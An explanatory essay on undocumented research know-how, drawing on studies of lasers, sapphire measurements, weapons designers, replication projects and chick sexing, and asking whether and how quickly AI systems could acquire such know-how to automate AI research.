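# Whether AI systems can acquire undocumented research know-how, and how quickly

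## What is undocumented research know-how, and why does it matter for AI forecasts?

Research know-how is the practical knowledge people need to do research well, such as which experiment to run next or when to distrust a result. Some of it is written down in papers, manuals and code. Researchers hold the rest in their habits and memories, and mostly learn it by working alongside one another. Philosophers and sociologists of science have studied this undocumented know-how since the 1950s. More recently, it has also interested people who forecast whether and when AI systems will take over research, especially AI research.

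One example from machine learning comes from Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an unusually frank account of how the company trained SmolLM3, a small language model (a program that learns to predict text), on 384 processors over nearly a month. Engineers follow such a run mainly through its loss curve, a graph of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, which should fall during training. Early on, the team replaced the software that feeds text to the model, and the curve became noisier. That could have meant many things, but the pattern was familiar because the same people had traced small spikes in a loss curve to a shuffling fault some years before. They checked and found that the new software was reading passages from each document in order, so one long, low-quality file of code could fill a whole batch and push the loss up.

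The next fault did not show up in the loss, which fell smoothly for two days. Then, after about a trillion tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), SmolLM3 was scoring worse on tests than the company's previous model had at the same stage, although the previous model was little more than half its size. Either the new design was bad or something was broken. The team had already tested each change of design and data in smaller runs, so they suspected the code that splits the model across processors, which those tests had never isolated. They trained a smaller model with and without the splitting, and the split version did worse. Because of a mistake in setting the random seed, the separate parts of the model had all started from the same random numbers. The team fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap and restarted the run. People who watched only the loss would have let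 the original run continue. Even after noticing the gap, a team less sure of what it had and had not tested might have abandoned a good design.

Hugging Face remarks that published reports show only what worked. This episode is now public, including the corrected lines of code, so anyone can learn about the seed bug by reading. It is less clear that reading can teach someone to recognize the signs of such a problem.

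### Unwritten and unwritable

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how they do it.

Polanyi also explained why people struggle to put such knowledge into words. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* distinguishes a person's focal awareness of an object from their subsidiary awareness of the clues that lead to it. Parts look different within a whole than they do in isolation. It would follow that someone who tries to list the clues has to focus on each one, and then no longer sees it as it appeared within the whole. An engineer who can tell from a curve that a training run is going wrong may be in this position, able to name a spike or two but not the overall shape that led to the judgement.

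Polanyi wrote about the individual knower, but the sociologist Harry Collins wanted to know how knowledge travels between groups, so he needed a definition he could apply to laboratories. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as things scientists can pass to each other by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" put into formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions.

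Undocumented know-how includes both what nobody has written down and what nobody can write down. More writing or recording can capture the first kind, but no amount of text is enough for the second, which has to be learned another way, such as through practice or working with people who have it. Discussions of AI often confuse the two. They also tend to assume that no machine can learn what nobody can state, which is a further claim that needs its own argument. People who cannot say how they recognise a face still recognise faces, and each time they do, they produce an example that a machine could in principle learn from.

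### Why know-how stays tacit

Collins listed five kinds of undocumented know-how while studying how physicists in Glasgow learned from a Moscow group to measure how long a sapphire crystal rings.

1. Concealed knowledge. The expert keeps a trick secret, or the journal has no room for it. Published reports are unlikely to mention the quality of the vacuum in exploratory runs, for instance.
2. Mismatched salience. A difficult experiment has any number of variables that might matter, and the two sides attend to different ones. The expert does not realise what needs saying and the learner does not know what to ask. The Moscow physicists hung their crystals on very short threads to save wasted set-ups, while the Glasgow group had been using long ones.
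3. Ostensive knowledge. Pointing, demonstrating or feeling gets across what words and photographs cannot, such as how much grease a thread should carry.
4. Unrecognized knowledge. The expert does something that matters without knowing that it matters, and the visitor copies the habit. Collins (2000), in the working-paper version of *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, gives the varnish that Stradivarius passed on to apprentices, whose importance people had only just recognised.
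5. Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge. People speak their native language acceptably without knowing how, and pass the ability on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Parts of experimental practice, Collins thinks, are similar.

Concealment and mismatched salience plainly belong to the "have not been" half. Ostensive knowledge belongs to the "cannot be" half, at least for words and pictures. Unrecognized knowledge can move between the halves, since a field that comes to understand its own methods can start writing them down. The fifth kind is disputed. Reductionists expect science to explain all human abilities one day at the level of brain and body, in which case this kind would count as unrecognized knowledge. Others hold that abilities like language are irreducibly social. Collins calls this kind vital to the debate over whether computers will ever fully match social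 beings. Yet he found no sign of it passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because the two groups already shared the same broad language of science, and Glasgow's delay had more ordinary causes.

Collins later regrouped all this into three kinds in the book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. He concedes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to the book's reviewers, that his earlier writings had conflated the three.

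Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Either someone is keeping it secret, or nobody has realized that others need to be told. The SmolLM3 seed was an example after the team found it and before they published it. To acquire relational knowledge, a learner needs a record or, if there isn't one, a person who will answer questions. People can make this knowledge explicit a bit at a time.

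Somatic tacit knowledge depends on what human bodies and brains can do. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle. In the laboratory, it includes knowing by feel when a thread is well greased. Skill at reading loss curves arguably belongs here too, insofar as it is a perceptual skill gained by looking at a great many of them. Collins holds that science could in principle spell out somatic knowledge, but a description of balancing is not enough to teach someone to ride. The learner also needs a suitable body, the equipment and practice.

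Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard is social. The research counterpart would be a sense of what a field currently counts as a convincing control or a problem worth a year's work. To acquire this knowledge, a learner has to belong to the community and stay in it as its standards change. Collins thinks this is the only kind of tacit knowledge that nobody can make explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he says he is not making a prophecy, since some genius might explain the social realm tomorrow.

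The three kinds usually occur together and are easy to confuse, because to someone who lacks them, each seems to require time with a person who knows. *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book, gives laboratory skills that spread only when staff travel as an example of collective knowledge. But Collins himself says that much of what the builders of an early laser had to learn from one another was relational. So if a skill has spread only through visits so far, that is weak evidence that it could not have spread in another way.

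### What learning means for an AI system

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training. In the first phase, called pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a short piece of text), and the training program compares the prediction with the actual text and shifts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. SmolLM3 has 3 billion weights and was pretrained on 11 trillion tokens. Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, which is more training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well.

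A model's weights stop changing when training ends. After that, it can learn only from the text in its context window, the text it can work from at one time, which might include instructions, a few papers and the output of the last experiment. This is called in-context learning, and what the model learns this way is lost when the text is removed. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, lists this among the well-known weaknesses of AI systems at the time. The systems could use their training data and whatever the task supplied, but unlike people, they could not accumulate skill over time.

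An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write code, launch an experiment, read the result and decide what to do next. Because a model's weights are a file, a company can run many copies of it at once. All copies start with the same abilities, but when one learns something in its context window, the others don't have that knowledge until it is passed on to them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points to Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents so that a single project can use more computing at once.

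Collins's three kinds correspond roughly to these mechanisms. Records can go into the training data or the context window. AI systems could get practice with equipment by running experiments as agents or through reinforcement learning. This is easier in AI research than in many fields because most of the equipment is software, which can be used without hands. Membership of a community has no obvious counterpart, but the closest is probably a system that works with people for a long time and has some way to retain what it learns from them.

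### Why forecasters care

Toner and colleagues divide AI research into engineering and science. Engineers write code, keep experiments running and fix bugs. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. People in the field call skill at the scientists' work research taste. Experimental taste is the part of it used to design experiments and interpret results once the problem has been chosen. Much of this skill is undocumented, and so is some of the engineers' skill, as the noisy curve showed.

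If AI systems are to automate AI research, they need this know-how or a substitute for it. Collins says one way a difficult procedure becomes routine is that somebody packages it in "turnkey" form, so that users no longer need the original skill. Such packaging is common in machine learning. Hugging Face advises teams to start from a proven model design because they then inherit what others learned from thousands of earlier experiments, and an AI system can inherit it just as well. The inheritance has limits, though. The seed bug was in the company's own training software, and it took people with know-how to trace it there. Brute force is another possible substitute, since an agent with poor judgement may still succeed by running far more experiments if someone pays for the computing.

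Forecasters disagree about how much still stands in the way of automating AI research. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. At the workshop, participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected automation to speed up progress enough to overcome each remaining bottleneck. The other suspected that the tasks AI has taken over so far are unusually easy to specify and score, so quick progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. Undocumented know-how is an obvious candidate for that obstacle, because a task is hard to specify and score when nobody can state its standards. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away most of the evidence against it. According to the research group Epoch AI, full automation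 of AI research has been so hard to measure that forecasters have relied on proxies such as growth in computing power, data and energy. None of these proxies measures know-how directly.

Part of the dispute comes from confusing three questions: whether AI systems can acquire the know-how, how fast they could do it, and what a delay would change. Someone can believe that AI systems will eventually acquire it but that this will take a decade, or that they will never acquire some of it but that this hardly matters because they can use a substitute.

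Whether AI systems can acquire undocumented know-how depends on the kind. For relational know-how, it depends on whether records exist and whether the system has access to them. For collective know-how, the question is more philosophical, though there is also the practical question of whether a system could match the results of good judgement by other means.

How quickly an AI system can acquire undocumented know-how depends partly on its sample efficiency, meaning how few examples or trials it needs to learn a skill. It also depends on how many of the trials must be run in sequence. When each result shapes the design of the next experiment, a thousand copies of the system cannot run the whole series at once.

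The effect of a delay depends on where it occurs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. If missing know-how holds back AI research, it postpones the start of any such loop, but this gives little evidence of how fast the loop would run afterwards. Toner and colleagues describe a later delay. AI systems might automate the work inside AI companies but still need large amounts of data, or slow trial and error, before they were much use in other fields. They suggest this lag could give governments and the rest of society time to respond.

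## How do researchers pass know-how on, and how long does it take?

Researchers pass on most of their undocumented know-how by visiting one another, telephoning and changing jobs. In the classic study of this, *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how seven British laboratories learned, or were still trying to learn, to build a laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced early in 1970. The laser suited his purpose because it either worked or didn't, so nobody could dispute which laboratories had learned to build it.

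### The TEA laser

The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser runs on carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure, about twice the highest pressure previously achieved in a gas laser. At high pressure, the electric discharge that powers the laser tends to break down into an arc, which the Canadians avoided by firing very short pulses across the gas. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and most of that was for things a laser laboratory would own anyway. Someone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days, while a second design might take several weeks because of the machining.

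Collins found the laboratories he studied by asking each one who else was building the laser. To find any that worked in isolation, he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked research grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work, but found no others. Two of the seven belonged to the government and five to universities. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

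The first formal article on the laser came out in June 1970, and papers citing it then appeared at a rate of about thirteen a quarter, in addition to preprints and internal reports. Several laboratories tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded. Part of the reason was that the early articles did little more than claim priority. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for someone else to do it. A much fuller article came later, with scale drawings, instructions for making the machining tool and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were right.

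Apart from the Canadian originators, the laboratories that built a working laser had learned how from a laboratory that already had one. Collins mapped twelve of these transfers. In four, someone worked or studied at the source laboratory for a time. The rest relied on visits and telephone calls, often several rounds of them, because a group would build the laser after a visit, find that it didn't work and have to ask again.

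One visit was rarely enough because the hosts did not fully understand their own lasers. One researcher had four conflicting theories of how the device worked. A Canadian recognised that another group's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer, a part that everyone then thought insignificant, but only because he had met the problem before. The electrodes, by contrast, needed less precision than the source laboratory implied. It supplied equations for their shape and suggested that the machining had to be very exact, which one British laboratory could not manage. Another British group filed the shape roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. Collins estimated that the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

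In Collins's study, every laboratory that taught another to build the laser had a working one itself. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one. He concluded that the knowledge could not be separated from the person carrying it. A simpler explanation is that people who have never got a laser to work cannot tell which details matter.

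Rivalry makes the evidence harder to interpret. Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one admitted to telling the truth but "not the whole truth". Some of what the British lacked was therefore secret, though how much is unknown. This fits Collins's later view that much of it was relational, meaning that others could have explained it but didn't. He also allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without any help. A British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with the second design.

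### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Secrecy played a smaller part in the sapphire case. The Glasgow physicists were trying to measure the crystal's quality factor, or Q, which is higher the longer the crystal rings. The Moscow group had been reporting values of up to 400 million for sapphire for about twenty years. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted high-Q mirrors, so groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow all tried to repeat the result. Until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million, and Collins found that some Western physicists had begun to doubt the Russian figures.

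In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Shortly afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a crystal behind. The Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it, but got no reading above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said.

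The Glasgow physicists kept trying because they had watched Checkhov work and trusted him. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. He and the Glasgow team spent ninety hours in the laboratory in one week and measured a Q of more than 100 million, the first such measurement in the West. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The Glasgow group had lacked some techniques, including the short threads, the right smear of grease and a quicker routine. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before every run, and Checkhov halved the time because a rougher vacuum was good enough for exploring. But the group's leader thought the main thing they learned was patience. They used to accept a value after a morning of runs that agreed with one another. Checkhov would spend days varying the set-up by tiny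 amounts before he believed such a number. The SmolLM3 team needed similar know-how about when to doubt a stable result.

Much of the technique was already in print. In a book, the Moscow group had recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal. The book also had a diagram showing a very short thread, but a reader could easily have thought the diagram was only schematic. So readers in the West had some of the facts but didn't know which to take literally.

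The twenty-year delay is a poor measure of how hard the skill was to learn, since Collins attributes only part of it to missing know-how. The two scientific communities had weak ties during the Cold War, and the Russians did nothing to correct the idea that they might have special crystals from military work. Once the two groups started visiting each other, they needed about a year, and three weeks of working together. Visits were not the only route, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the result independently, hanging the crystal from tungsten wire.

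### Learning and losing judgement

Both of those cases concern getting apparatus to work. Judging whether an untried design will work is closer to research taste, and it seems to take much longer to learn. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied this judgement among designers at nuclear weapons laboratories. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the research drew on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff about unclassified aspects of how they worked.

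The designers relied on large computer programs that simulated a design's behaviour, and they knew the simulations were approximations. They described judgement as a feel for which parts of a simulation to trust and which small changes would matter. Newcomers acquired it by working beside senior designers, who checked the newcomers' simulations and interpretations of test results. One interviewee said that a new designer with a suitable physics background needed "five years to become useful", and full training might take ten. Another had tried to put all of the knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic". By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of about eighty around 1976. Another interviewee put the late-1980s number at about seventy.

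Part of those ten years may have been spent waiting for tests. Designers valued full-scale tests because they showed whether a design had worked, regardless of anyone's seniority. But tests were expensive and rare, and one designer guessed that only about one in twenty proposals reached the test schedule. People who seldom find out whether their judgements were right will be slow to improve them, even with a good teacher.

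The interviews also suggest how laboratories lose judgement. During a three-year voluntary pause in testing that began in 1958, some senior people left and the laboratories relied more on their programs. One interviewee remembered people starting to believe their calculations, adding that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". The laboratories still had the equations and programs but were losing the knowledge of when to doubt them. Testing stopped again in the 1990s, and Gusterson (2005) describes the remaining staff trying to train a new generation with simulations and with test data that had sat in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s.

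MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if nuclear weapons design ceased and nobody trained successors, the weapons would, in a qualified sense, have been "uninvented". Later designers would still have the documents but would have to redo much of the original learning. They pointed to Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952 with full access to the written knowledge of the first, Los Alamos. Livermore's first two tests failed, and it had no success until March 1955. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi add that Soviet physicists copying an American design from a detailed description took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original.

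Each example has another explanation. Livermore had chosen to try something new rather than copy Los Alamos. The Soviet Union had to build an industry in a country wrecked by war, which would have taken years even with perfect know-how. MacKenzie acknowledges that the first tests of the countries that followed the United States all seem to have succeeded, mostly without much contact with earlier programmes, and that this counts against a strong version of the thesis. He also warns that the interviewees had a stake in the answer. Some were fighting a ban on testing, and all belonged to an elite whose jobs depended on the idea that judgement is scarce.

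The ten-year figure therefore comes from experts' recollections of their own training. Dennis also gives it in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, but he draws on the same group of scholars, so this hardly counts as a second measurement. His own conclusion is more modest than theirs. He expects a programme without the know-how to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but thinks the lack is unlikely to stop it.

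### Outsiders with a library

In 1964 Livermore began something like the opposite test, giving recent physics PhDs with no background in weapons the task of producing a "credible" weapon design from public sources. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry about how many countries might follow the first four in building nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, has collected the surviving documents. Three people took part over three years and did about three person-years of work in total. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because the managers feared that raised eyebrows or surprised expressions would give something away. In Collins's terms, the managers were trying to rule out everything except explicit knowledge.

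James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, told government audiences afterwards that the project had been a success. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) accepts his assessment without question and concludes that a lack of scientific know-how was not what limited would-be nuclear states.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thinks the evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Government reviewers have blacked out the passages that would show whether the design was any good. The remaining fragments of the laboratory's own critique describe the team's confidence in its predictions as unwarranted. The most favorable assessment Wellerstein could find was a remark by Frank that one of the participants repeated to a newspaper decades later. The National Security Archive has since published documents that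 strengthen the case a little, because they show that Frank called the experiment a success at the time, but they still leave out the reasons.

Even if Frank was right, the team only produced a design on paper and never had to get anything to work, which is where the laser builders failed. The team was also unusually strong. When an audience member asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and said that these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They may also have had more help than the rules imply. According to Nautilus, they could describe a test in writing, and anonymous weapons designers would calculate the result and send it back. Such answers carry some of the experts' judgement, even without face-to-face contact.

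They also had the advantage of knowing that it could be done. People who know that success is possible persist for longer, and they can learn that it is possible from something as brief as a newspaper report. A physicist told Collins much the same about the helium–neon laser, which takes so much patience to start that nobody would believe in it without knowing that it works.

### What published methods leave out

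There are only a few of these cases, and the people who studied them were looking for know-how that was hard to pass on. Collins said the laser was probably an unusually good illustration of his thesis, because the field was too new for scientists to have picked up the skills during their training, and because much of the skill was visible in the apparatus.

*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that set out, between 2013 and 2020, to repeat 193 experiments from 53 much-cited papers chosen for their influence on the field. Before starting each experiment, the team tried to write a complete protocol from the published paper, but they never succeeded. They needed only a few clarifications for 17 experiments, some for 77, a moderate number for 60, and a great deal of help for the remaining 39.

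The team could not count on that help. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help at all or did not reply. For 136 experiments, the team needed materials it could not buy, such as a cell line or a strain of mouse, and the authors were willing to share at least some of them for 94. Because of missing details, missing data and problems in the lab, the project completed only 50 of 193 experiments.

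Most of what the papers left out was routine detail that somebody knew and could have written down, such as catalogue numbers, how densely to grow the cells, how many to inject into each mouse, and on which day to measure. One research team replied in full with the mouse strain numbers, the injection details, a microscopy protocol and the raw data, and the experiment could go ahead. So the sample shows that published methods are almost never enough, but it is mainly evidence about relational know-how. Even so, after expert reviewers had approved the protocols, 67% still needed changes once work began, and the laboratories could make only 41% of those changes. Some of the changes may have been needed because of know-how that nobody had thought to mention, and others because of how living material behaves.

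If missing know-how were the main reason that replications fail, good answers from the original authors should have raised the success rate. The project's companion analysis, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, found no consistent, significant link between success and either the quality of the authors' clarifications or their sharing of materials. Of 97 positive effects in the original experiments, 42 reappeared in the same direction at the usual level of statistical significance, and the typical effect was 85% smaller than the original. Many of the original results were probably exaggerated or wrong, and know-how can't help anyone reproduce an effect that doesn't exist. The analysis covers only experiments that the project finished, and some of those that most needed the authors' help were never completed. Even so, it gives good reason not to attribute every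 failed replication to missing know-how.

### Weeks, years and decades

A visit of a week or two can be enough when both sides already share most of their training. The Glasgow physicists had years of experience with delicate measurements before they met Checkhov, and the number of visits a laser group needed depended partly on what its members could already do. An apprenticeship of five to ten years teaches that background as well as judgement, so its length can't be compared directly with that of a one-week visit.

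The decades are mostly the time before people who had the know-how met people who wanted it. An exception is know-how that people do not know they have. An essay on the blog Nintil describes the case of Fogbank, a material for nuclear weapons that American manufacturers tried to make again after a gap of decades. They had the original instructions and could talk to people from the original project, but it still took many years and millions of dollars. The process had depended on an impurity that nobody on the first team knew was important, so the manufacturers could not learn about it from them and had to find it by experiment.

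Contact also takes up the teacher's time. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that invitations to speak and attend conferences had stopped his development work for a full year, in which he travelled 86,000 miles. The British laboratory that helped most of the others became harder to approach as it received more enquiries. An AI system that had to learn by working alongside human experts would also be limited by how much time they had, at least the first time.

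A piece of know-how usually gets easier to pass on as it ages. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Dennis describes how manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, which users now learn to operate without having trained under the inventor. Particle accelerators followed the same pattern. In the 1930s even Merle Tuve, an outstanding physicist, brought in a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory where the cyclotron was invented to be sure of building one. Today a chip-maker can buy an accelerator. Within a few years of the TEA laser's announcement, two Canadian firms were making it under licence, and one British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own.

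That is why Nintil complains that people who tell these stories treat "hard" as "impossible". But the machines become available after researchers have understood a technique well enough to package it, and by then they have usually moved on to something that nobody can package yet. Collins points out that new experiments will keep going through a stage in which people can learn parts of them only from one another.

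Collins also suggested an easy way to shorten that stage. Scientists could report how many attempts a result took the first time and how many it takes now. In his made-up example, a group needs 17 months and about 165 runs for its first success, then around seven runs for each new sample. With a note like this, the Glasgow group would have known not to stop after a morning, though not how much grease to put on a thread.

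## How much of what experts know can be put into words?

When experts explain how they do something, they often unintentionally leave out half the steps or more. Careful questioning recovers some of the missing steps, so experts can describe part of the skill that seems impossible to put into words. Psychologists have tried to measure how large that part is, mostly in small studies of tasks much simpler than research.

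### What experts leave out

Many of these measurements come from cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for finding out what skilled people do, notice and decide as they work. An analyst might watch experts at work, ask them to think aloud, or question them closely about a particular past case.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examines videos of three experts teaching cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers drew up a reference list of 46 steps with the help of three other surgeons, then compared it with what the experts had said. On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, only 13% of the time. In interviews about the operation,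 the same three experts described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting.

Prompting recovered a good deal, but a third of the list was still missing. The true gap could be larger, because a step that every surgeon forgot to mention would not be on the list. It could also be smaller, because the comparison used transcripts, and students may have seen things that the teachers didn't say. The exact percentages don't mean much, since they come from three teachers and one operation. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, give a round figure of 70% for the decisions experts omit when describing a complex task, but that figure comes from the announcement of a training course.

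*Experimental design and analysis strategies* (Feldon, 2007) found that researchers could state their overall strategy clearly. Some began with a strong prediction, some with a complicated exploratory design, and others with the simplest design they could find. But they omitted at least 48% of the steps they took to design experiments and evaluate the results. In *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010), psychology researchers explained their thinking as they designed a simulated experiment and analysed its data. Their explanations were largely inaccurate, especially where the thinking was more abstract, such as when they were sizing up a situation or building a mental model of it. This kind of thinking is close to experimental taste, which suggests that advice from good researchers may be wrong about how they work as well as incomplete.

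The usual explanation is that practised steps become automatic, so people stop attending to them and have to guess when asked about them later. Asking about particular cases works better than asking for general rules. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the example of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. By asking them about specific incidents, analysts identified a range of cues. Some had never appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After confirming the findings with nurses at another hospital, the analysts wrote a programme to train new staff to recognise the cues.

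Instruction based on such interviews consistently works better than experts' unaided explanations. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* attributes this mainly to more specific content rather than better presentation. A patient interviewer can therefore draw out a lot of undocumented know-how, but few research groups have ever had one.

### A minute's instruction in chick sexing

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males within hours of hatching. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent, looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and sorts around 1,000 birds an hour with more than 98% accuracy. Philosophers like the example because sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide (Horsey, 2002, *The art of chicken sexing*).

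In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar turned part of this skill into a page of instructions. Biederman, a psychologist, had looked on and off for almost twenty years at a published set of 18 pictures of chicks' genitals without seeing what distinguished the sexes. He and Shiffrar showed the pictures to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered. Once they knew where to look, the psychologists noticed that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson had not given them this description, but he agreed with it when they showed him a sketch.

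They then tested the rule on students and university staff with no experience of chicks. Before instruction, the novices classified 60.5% of the pictures correctly; guessing would give 50%. After about a minute with the instructions, they got 84% right. A comparison group that only looked at the pictures again did slightly worse the second time. Five professionals, who had done the job full-time for 24 years on average, scored 72% on the same pictures. After instruction, the novices also tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals, which they had not done before.

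The novices had not become better than the professionals at the job. The pictures came from a catalogue of rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how common each type is, the professionals' score rose to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%. The professionals also couldn't press on the bump and watch how it changes, as they usually do, and in one picture the angle made a female's bump look convex to all five of them. The researchers tested the rule on the same 18 pictures they had derived it from, so the study doesn't show how well it works on new ones. No novice handled a live bird, and Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that the novices could have matched the professionals at work straight away.

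A diagram like the one in the instructions might have saved the professionals much of their first few months of training. None remembered seeing one. They had learned by sexing live birds and having experts check the results. They estimated that it had taken them between six weeks and three and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and two to six years to reach their best. They spent much of the later period learning rare types that can't be sexed with the simple rule. Learning these requires examples, which Biederman and Shiffrar suggested collecting in an album so that trainees wouldn't have to wait for the rare types to hatch.

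### When to trust an expert's intuition

It makes sense to check whether an expert's intuitions are good before trying to extract them. Daniel Kahneman is known for showing how intuitive judgement fails, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and others whose intuition works. After several years of looking for the source of their disagreement, they found that they mostly agreed.

In their view, skilled intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back what the expert has learned from similar situations. Chess masters can recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. This kind of skill develops only if the environment is regular enough for the cues to predict what will happen, and the person has had enough practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is skilled, because unskilled intuitions can feel just as convincing.

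Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found expertise among physicists, mathematicians, astronomers and livestock judges, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. They also think most professionals are skilled at only some parts of their job, even if they feel equally confident in all of them.

Research seems to be like this. Tracing a fault meets both conditions fairly well. The SmolLM3 engineers, for example, knew within a day that they had suspected the right code. Choosing what to work on meets them poorly. The results may take years, they depend on much more than the choice, and nobody learns what the rejected projects would have produced. Weapons designers, who seldom saw their proposals tested, were in a similar position. Kahneman describes professionals who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but little on their long-term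 ones, and become overconfident about the long-term ones. A senior researcher could easily be one of them.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed gifted at predicting which patients would get typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch without washing his hands, and so infected them himself. A laboratory head who gives favoured projects the best staff and most computing time may see them succeed for a similar reason. If many published effects are exaggerated, as the attempts to repeat cancer experiments suggest, researchers have been learning partly from false successes.

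In at least one part of experimental design, choosing a sample size, there is direct evidence that written rules work better than experts' intuition. In 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experts in research methods, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various studies. The experts relied on intuition and chose badly, although they certainly knew the rules that would have given better answers. Kahneman and Tversky recommended that researchers calculate the number instead. An AI system that did this would choose better than the experts without having their intuition, but one trained to imitate them would learn their mistake.

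### From stated rules to learned examples

AI developers long faced the practical problem of getting knowledge out of experts. Expert systems, which many companies built in the 1980s, worked from explicit rules of the form "if these symptoms are present, suspect this disease". Engineers obtained many of the rules by interviewing specialists. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the example of Cyc, which looked up rules in a pre-programmed store as it worked.

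The interviews became a bottleneck, and the studies of experts help explain why. If a surgeon leaves out most of the decisions, the engineer's program will lack them, and if a psychologist's account of their own reasoning is wrong, the rules will be wrong too. Rules can also have exceptions. In chick sexing, the rule about convex bumps covers most birds, but rare types need other rules, and which feature matters depends on the type. Someone has to notice each exception, find an expert who can explain it, and check that the new rule doesn't interfere with the old ones.

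Learning from examples removes the need to interview experts. The expert only has to make decisions, and the program looks for a way to reproduce them. Lewis Goldberg tested a very simple version of this in a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe. Twenty-nine clinicians judged whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that weighted the scales to predict that clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. The clinicians were inconsistent, while each formula applied the same weights every time.

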